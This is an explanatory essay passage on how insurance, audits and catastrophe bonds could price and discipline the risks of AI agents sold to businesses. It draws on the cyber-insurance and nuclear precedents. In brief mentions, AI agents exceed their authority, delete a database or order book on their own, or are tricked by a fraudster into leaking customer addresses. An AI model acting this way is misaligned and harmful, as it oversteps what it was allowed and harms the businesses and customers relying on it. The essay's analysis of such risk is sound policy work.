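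Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue see insurance as a form of private regulation. According to a Jotwell review of their work, insurers are expert at collecting and sorting information about risk, and competition gives them a motive to reduce it that government regulators lack. The Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* describes how competition also punishes bad judgment, because insurers that react slowly to rising costs end up with too many risky customers at too low a price and have to change course or go out of business.

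The retailer would learn the insurer's opinion from the premium. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60% of their premiums in claims. At $100,000 per failure, A's agent causes an average of $1 of losses per task and B's causes $10. If the insurer pays out half of the premium in claims, cover costs $2 a task with A's agent and $20 with B's. B charges $2 less per task for its agent, so choosing B would leave the retailer $16 a task worse off. The retailer could work this out before signing a contract, without suffering any failures.

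However, companies don't need insurance against harm they will never have to pay for. Insurance therefore probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the law first makes them liable, according to comments the Institute for Law & AI (2025) published on a draft Californian policy report.

### How an insurer reaches its judgment

An insurer assesses an applicant, sets a premium, attaches conditions, pays or disputes claims, and adjusts the premium at renewal. Each step is harder when failures are rare, delayed or linked to one another.

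Insurers normally rely on past claims to assess a risk, a process known as underwriting. If there are hardly any claims, the insurer has to test the product or study how it might fail. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests AI models for weaknesses before it agrees to cover them, according to Newsmax. It also checks whether the customer manages risk in line with international standards, and it declines to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health.

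Rare failures also make the premium uncertain. If the insurer has records of 100,000 tasks by A's agent, none of which went badly wrong, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean losses of $3 a task. An insurer that charges for this possibility triples the price of covering an agent whose true losses are $1 a task, so the careful vendor's customers pay more because the insurer has too little data.

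Conditions on cover can reduce losses directly. An insurer might require that a person approve any refund above $500, or that the agent have no access token that can delete a database, like the one the agent at PocketOS had. But the insurer has to know which precautions work, and conditions can also discourage honesty. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a suggestion by David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force. He wrote that if a company reported a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny cover to the company's executives. Sacks saw this as a way to help enforce the agreement, but it would also give executives a reason not to put problems in writing.

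Whether an insurer pays a late claim depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers events that happen during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. If a shopper complains two years later about bad warranty advice and the retailer has since dropped its claims-made policy, the retailer bears the loss. Under an occurrence policy the insurer pays, but it has set premiums for two years without knowing about the fault.

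Repricing can work very badly when harm surfaces late, as it did with asbestos. Exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits decades later, when raising a company's premium could no longer change what it had done. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, is also useless if the customer has gone out of business by then. Underwriters may charge too little for such risks, because they win the business now and leave the claims to their successors. The same problem could arise within a couple of years for an AI model that its developer withdraws after six months.

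### One large loss or ten thousand linked claims

Insurers worry less about a single huge loss than about many claims with the same cause. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's mistake, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). At $1 million each, those claims would total $10 billion. A policy limit caps what an insurer pays one customer, but not the total it pays across thousands of policies.

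Linked claims cost more to insure than independent ones, even if average losses are the same. Vendor B's thousand customers can expect about 500 failures in two and a half months, costing $50 million in total. If the failures are independent, the total will very rarely exceed $57 million, so an insurer that has collected $50 million for claims needs only about another $7 million in reserve.

In the case where B's failures all arrive together, there is a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster. The average loss is still $50 million, but the insurer needs $950 million in reserve. If investors want 10% a year for tying up that money, the insurer has to add about $20 million to its premiums for the period.

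Selling to more of B's customers would make this worse, because they would all claim at the same time. An insurer can spread its policies across agents that use different models, but only a handful of companies supply the leading models. A single agent can also cause many claims at one business. An article in the National Law Review notes that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers now exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once. A retailer's policy may therefore exclude its largest potential loss.

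### What insurers covered in December 2026

Most insurance against AI losses is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. According to Hindustan Times, Aon estimates that silent policies cover over 90% of insured AI risk. Insurers have been trying to end silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses.

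Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI explicitly. The table lists the main exclusions and some of the policies on offer.

| Form or policy | Effect on AI losses |
|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) from generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Excludes only the personal and advertising injury |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |
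| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Excludes any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |
| Leading cyber policies | Cover security failures that AI causes and payment fraud that uses deepfakes, often up to a low limit |
| Munich Re's AI policy | Covers errors by AI models, up to $50 million |
| Cowbell's AI policy, due on 1 January 2027 | Covers small and medium-sized US businesses when AI agents exceed their authority, expose data or produce unsafe output |

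A retailer whose general liability policy includes CG 40 47 would probably have no cover if a shopper followed the agent's advice on assembling a bunk bed and the bed collapsed on a child. The exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and the National Law Review warns that this phrase is often broader than business people expect, since AI need not be the only cause. Berkley's exclusion is even broader, but another article in the National Law Review suggests that a definition of AI wide enough to include predictive text may be ambiguous, so courts could read it against the insurer.

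The retailer's cyber policy might pay if a fraudster tricked the agent into leaking addresses. It is less likely to pay if the agent deleted the order book on its own, because cyber policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder. Even when a cyber policy covers AI, a company with $5 million of cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim, in an example from Infosecurity Magazine. Cowbell's policy addresses part of this gap. According to the National Law Review, it can cover misdirected transactions and the cost of correcting an agent's output, as well as claims by other people.

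Excluding AI losses, rather than charging for them, lets insurers keep selling ordinary cover for now, as the National Law Review explains. If they left their old wording alone, they might have to pay claims they never priced, and if they turned away every business using AI, they would lose much of their market. Competition may limit these exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Meanwhile, ISO's parent company, Verisk, is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

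These exclusions do little to discipline vendors, because they treat all AI products alike. A retailer loses the same cover whichever vendor's agent it uses, so the exclusions don't reward safer vendors. CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from activities they can't insure. That seems too strong for AI, since businesses have adopted it quickly while hardly any of their insurance policies mentioned it.

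### What a small policy tells a buyer

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, offers a judgment about individual products. It has developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An auditor tests an agent against the standard, and a vendor whose agent passes can buy insurance for losses the agent causes. The insurance is supposed to discourage lenient audits, since they lead to claims.

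Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for this approach with AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They compare it to fire insurance in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. All three have a commercial interest in the idea. Whether insurance keeps auditors honest depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC's backers at Lloyd's pay them, AIUC risks only its future business when it approves a bad agent.

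The size of the policy also matters. A policy worth far less than the possible loss still shows that an outsider has looked at the risk and is willing to bear some of it, as Hindustan Times notes. But a small limit gives the insurer little reason to look closely. Suppose that an audit costs $50,000 and could reveal that the yearly chance of a claim for the full limit $L$ is 1 percentage point higher than the insurer thought. The audit is worth its cost only if

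$$0.01 \times L > \$50{,}000, \quad \text{that is, when } L > \$5\text{ million}.$$

An insurer with a $1 million limit would be better off skipping the audit. Even a large limit may leave little for each customer. If a vendor's $50 million policy has to compensate a thousand retailers for the same failure, each gets $50,000 on average, half the cost of one serious failure in the earlier examples.

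A buyer would learn more from the premium. If a vendor pays $1 million a year for $50 million of cover, its insurer presumably believes the chance of paying the full amount is below 2% a year. Trout puts the typical premium for cyber insurance at 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit, and insurers told him to expect about 6 to 10% for AI catastrophes. Vendors rarely publish what they pay, but a buyer can ask for the premium, the limit and the exclusions along with the insurance certificate.

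### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make a vendor less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, known as moral hazard. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says he is a research fellow at AIUC, but that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

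The effect of mandatory insurance depends heavily on whether the insurer can observe how much care a vendor takes. Two vendors from the earlier judgment-proof example could each cause a $100 million disaster, with a 10% chance if the vendor takes no care and a 2% chance if it spends $3.2 million on care. Suppose the law requires both to insure the full amount. The table shows the chance of disaster if the insurer charges each vendor exactly its expected losses, and if the insurer cannot observe care and charges a fixed premium.

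| Vendor's assets | No insurance | Insurer sees how careful the vendor is | Insurer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| $100 million | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Insurance makes the poorer vendor five times safer if the insurer can observe how careful vendors are. Otherwise, the poorer vendor stays as dangerous as before and the richer vendor loses its reason to be careful. The poorer vendor also won't choose to buy full cover, because care and the premium would cost it $5.2 million a year, while without insurance it expects to pay only $2 million in damages.

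Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic harm to outsiders, where he thinks markets do least, and to help least with small, frequent harm to customers. Insurers also try harder to prevent harm when one claim could ruin them. The research he cites on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

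He therefore proposes a narrow mandate. Only the few developers of the most advanced models would have to carry insurance. Each would need at least $2 billion in coverage, required only for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or chemical and biological attacks. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive is not independent and does not spread the risk beyond the parent.

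No insurer sells such a policy. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that cover worth billions of dollars for these liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout proposes a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to check that the others were careful. If the companies refused to form one, the government could make insurers form a joint pool, which would charge more.

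If a mutual had only a few members and the leading models shared a weakness, several members could suffer disasters at once, and the rest might not have enough money to pay the claims. Members would also have to reveal their safety problems to their closest competitors. Even a successful mutual wouldn't cover the retailer's leaked addresses or mistaken refunds, because those losses would be far too small.

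### The precedent of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have worked on a similar problem for more than two decades, with discouraging results, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that often didn't show whether a safeguard was set up properly, and they feared that closer inspection would drive customers to less demanding rivals. They mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount.

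An insurer that can't tell good risks from bad ones is like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market. If half of its customers use A's agent and half use B's, losses average $5.50 a task. A's customers, whose losses average only $1 a task, may go without cover if the premium is $5.50. As they leave, the average loss rises towards $10, until only B's customers have insurance.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond a password. AI insurers could start with similar methods, because testers can attack an AI system cheaply, which they could not safely do to a nuclear reactor. He also argues that crude premiums are useful. If the premium depends only on how much customers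 use an agent, a vendor that doubles its sales pays twice as much, which discourages reckless expansion. But two vendors of the same size would pay the same premium, so a retailer could not use it to tell which is safer.

Multi-factor authentication is a fair test of the two positions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. This is partly because the lawyers insurers provide after an attack sometimes keep investigators' findings off the record, so that nobody can use them in court. Doing so lowers the customer's liability but doesn't make its systems more secure.

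Trout agrees that this happens and wants the law to prevent it by requiring companies to report incidents and making developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault. Developers would then gain less by hiding evidence of negligence. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour mandatory reporting. They add that insurers may handle some AI risks well, such as driverless car crashes, because the crashes are visible and frequent enough to count.

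Cyber insurers have learned to protect themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Trout takes this as evidence that they price the overall risk well, though he acknowledges that exclusions and low limits also helped. Insurers' profits do not show that their customers became safer, and Schwarcz and Wolff dispute that they did.

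Schwarcz has also argued, with the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, that insurers are weak regulators in general. Sceptics like them see most of insurers' precautions as a remedy for moral hazard that insurance created. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition is a problem, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because the risk has fallen and it did not pay for the improvement.

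Trout answers the second objection by proposing a single specialised insurer, which would have no rivals to lose customers to. He cites research suggesting that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses, and notes that even the sceptics think specialised insurers can be effective. But he warns that where the law requires proof of negligence, a monopoly insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standard of care low, because courts often judge care by what is normal in the industry.

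### Nuclear power as a worked example

Trout's main precedent is American nuclear power. In its early years, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who would be liable, required operators to carry insurance, and promised government support for losses beyond the insured amount. Insurers responded by forming a pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Reactor operators later set up their own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover other risks.

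American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the power stations it covers. Their findings determine an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the premium. These ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's mostly private safety index. This is good evidence that insurers can tell better operators from worse ones without waiting for an accident, though the agreement is about how well each station is run, not how often disasters happen.

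There is also some evidence on how well insurers judge the risk of disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, or once every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once every two centuries for the same fleet. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. This comparison may overstate the insurers' skill, because the 1981 study may have used premiums set after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which the government's experts could not have known about in 1975.

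Serious safety incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. Their contribution is hard to isolate because federal inspectors and the industry's own safety body were at work over the same period. Insurers have never agreed to bear the full cost of a disaster, and the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than it was in 1957.

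AI developers would be harder to inspect in this way. A reactor stays in one place for decades, so an inspector can return to check whether the operator fixed a fault, and the operator has reason to avoid a surcharge it may pay for years. An AI model may be available for only a few months, so an insurer would have to judge how a company develops and tests its models in general, with less evidence about which practices prevent disasters.

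### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can take on losses that are too large for insurers. Since the 1990s, insurers have sold catastrophe bonds to help pay for damage from hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a secure account, typically for three to five years. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back with more interest than a safe investment would earn. An AI developer could sell a similar bond, and victims could collect from the account even if the developer went bankrupt.

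Buyers of AI services would gain a public price for risk. Let $q$ be the yearly chance that investors lose everything, $r$ the interest rate on a safe investment, and $y$ the rate on the bond. Investors who care only about the average return will accept the bond if

$$(1-q)(1+y) = 1+r.$$

With a safe rate of 4%, a bond with a 1% chance of loss has to pay about 5.1%, and one with a 5% chance has to pay about 9.5%. Investors also want extra return for taking a risk, so the rates overstate the danger, but the retailer could still compare two developers' bonds. If investors suspected that a developer had become careless, they would want a higher rate on its next bond, and the retailer would see the change without testing anything.

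The hard part is defining the trigger, the event that makes investors pay. An earthquake bond can use a magnitude that independent instruments record within minutes, but no such instrument exists for AI failures. If the bond pays only after a court finds the developer responsible, the finding may come after the bond has expired. If it pays when the developer reports an incident, the developer controls whether its investors lose their money, and reporting one will make it more expensive to borrow from them again.

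Even a payout tied to measurable triggers can come too late. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to help poor countries in a pandemic. The bonds would pay out to those countries only if an outbreak met a set of conditions, including the number of deaths and how fast cases were growing. Covid-19 met all of them only in April 2020, when it had already spread around the world.

Developers could avoid this problem by each defining their own trigger and leaving investors to judge it. Investors would probably charge more for a vague trigger, but they have no reason to object to a narrow one, because it makes them less likely to lose their money. A developer could therefore lower its interest rate by leaving out the failures that buyers most need to know about. If vendor A's bond paid for any large data leak and vendor B's paid only when more than 50 people died, B's would probably carry the lower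 rate. A retailer that compared the rates without reading the triggers could then choose the less safe agent.
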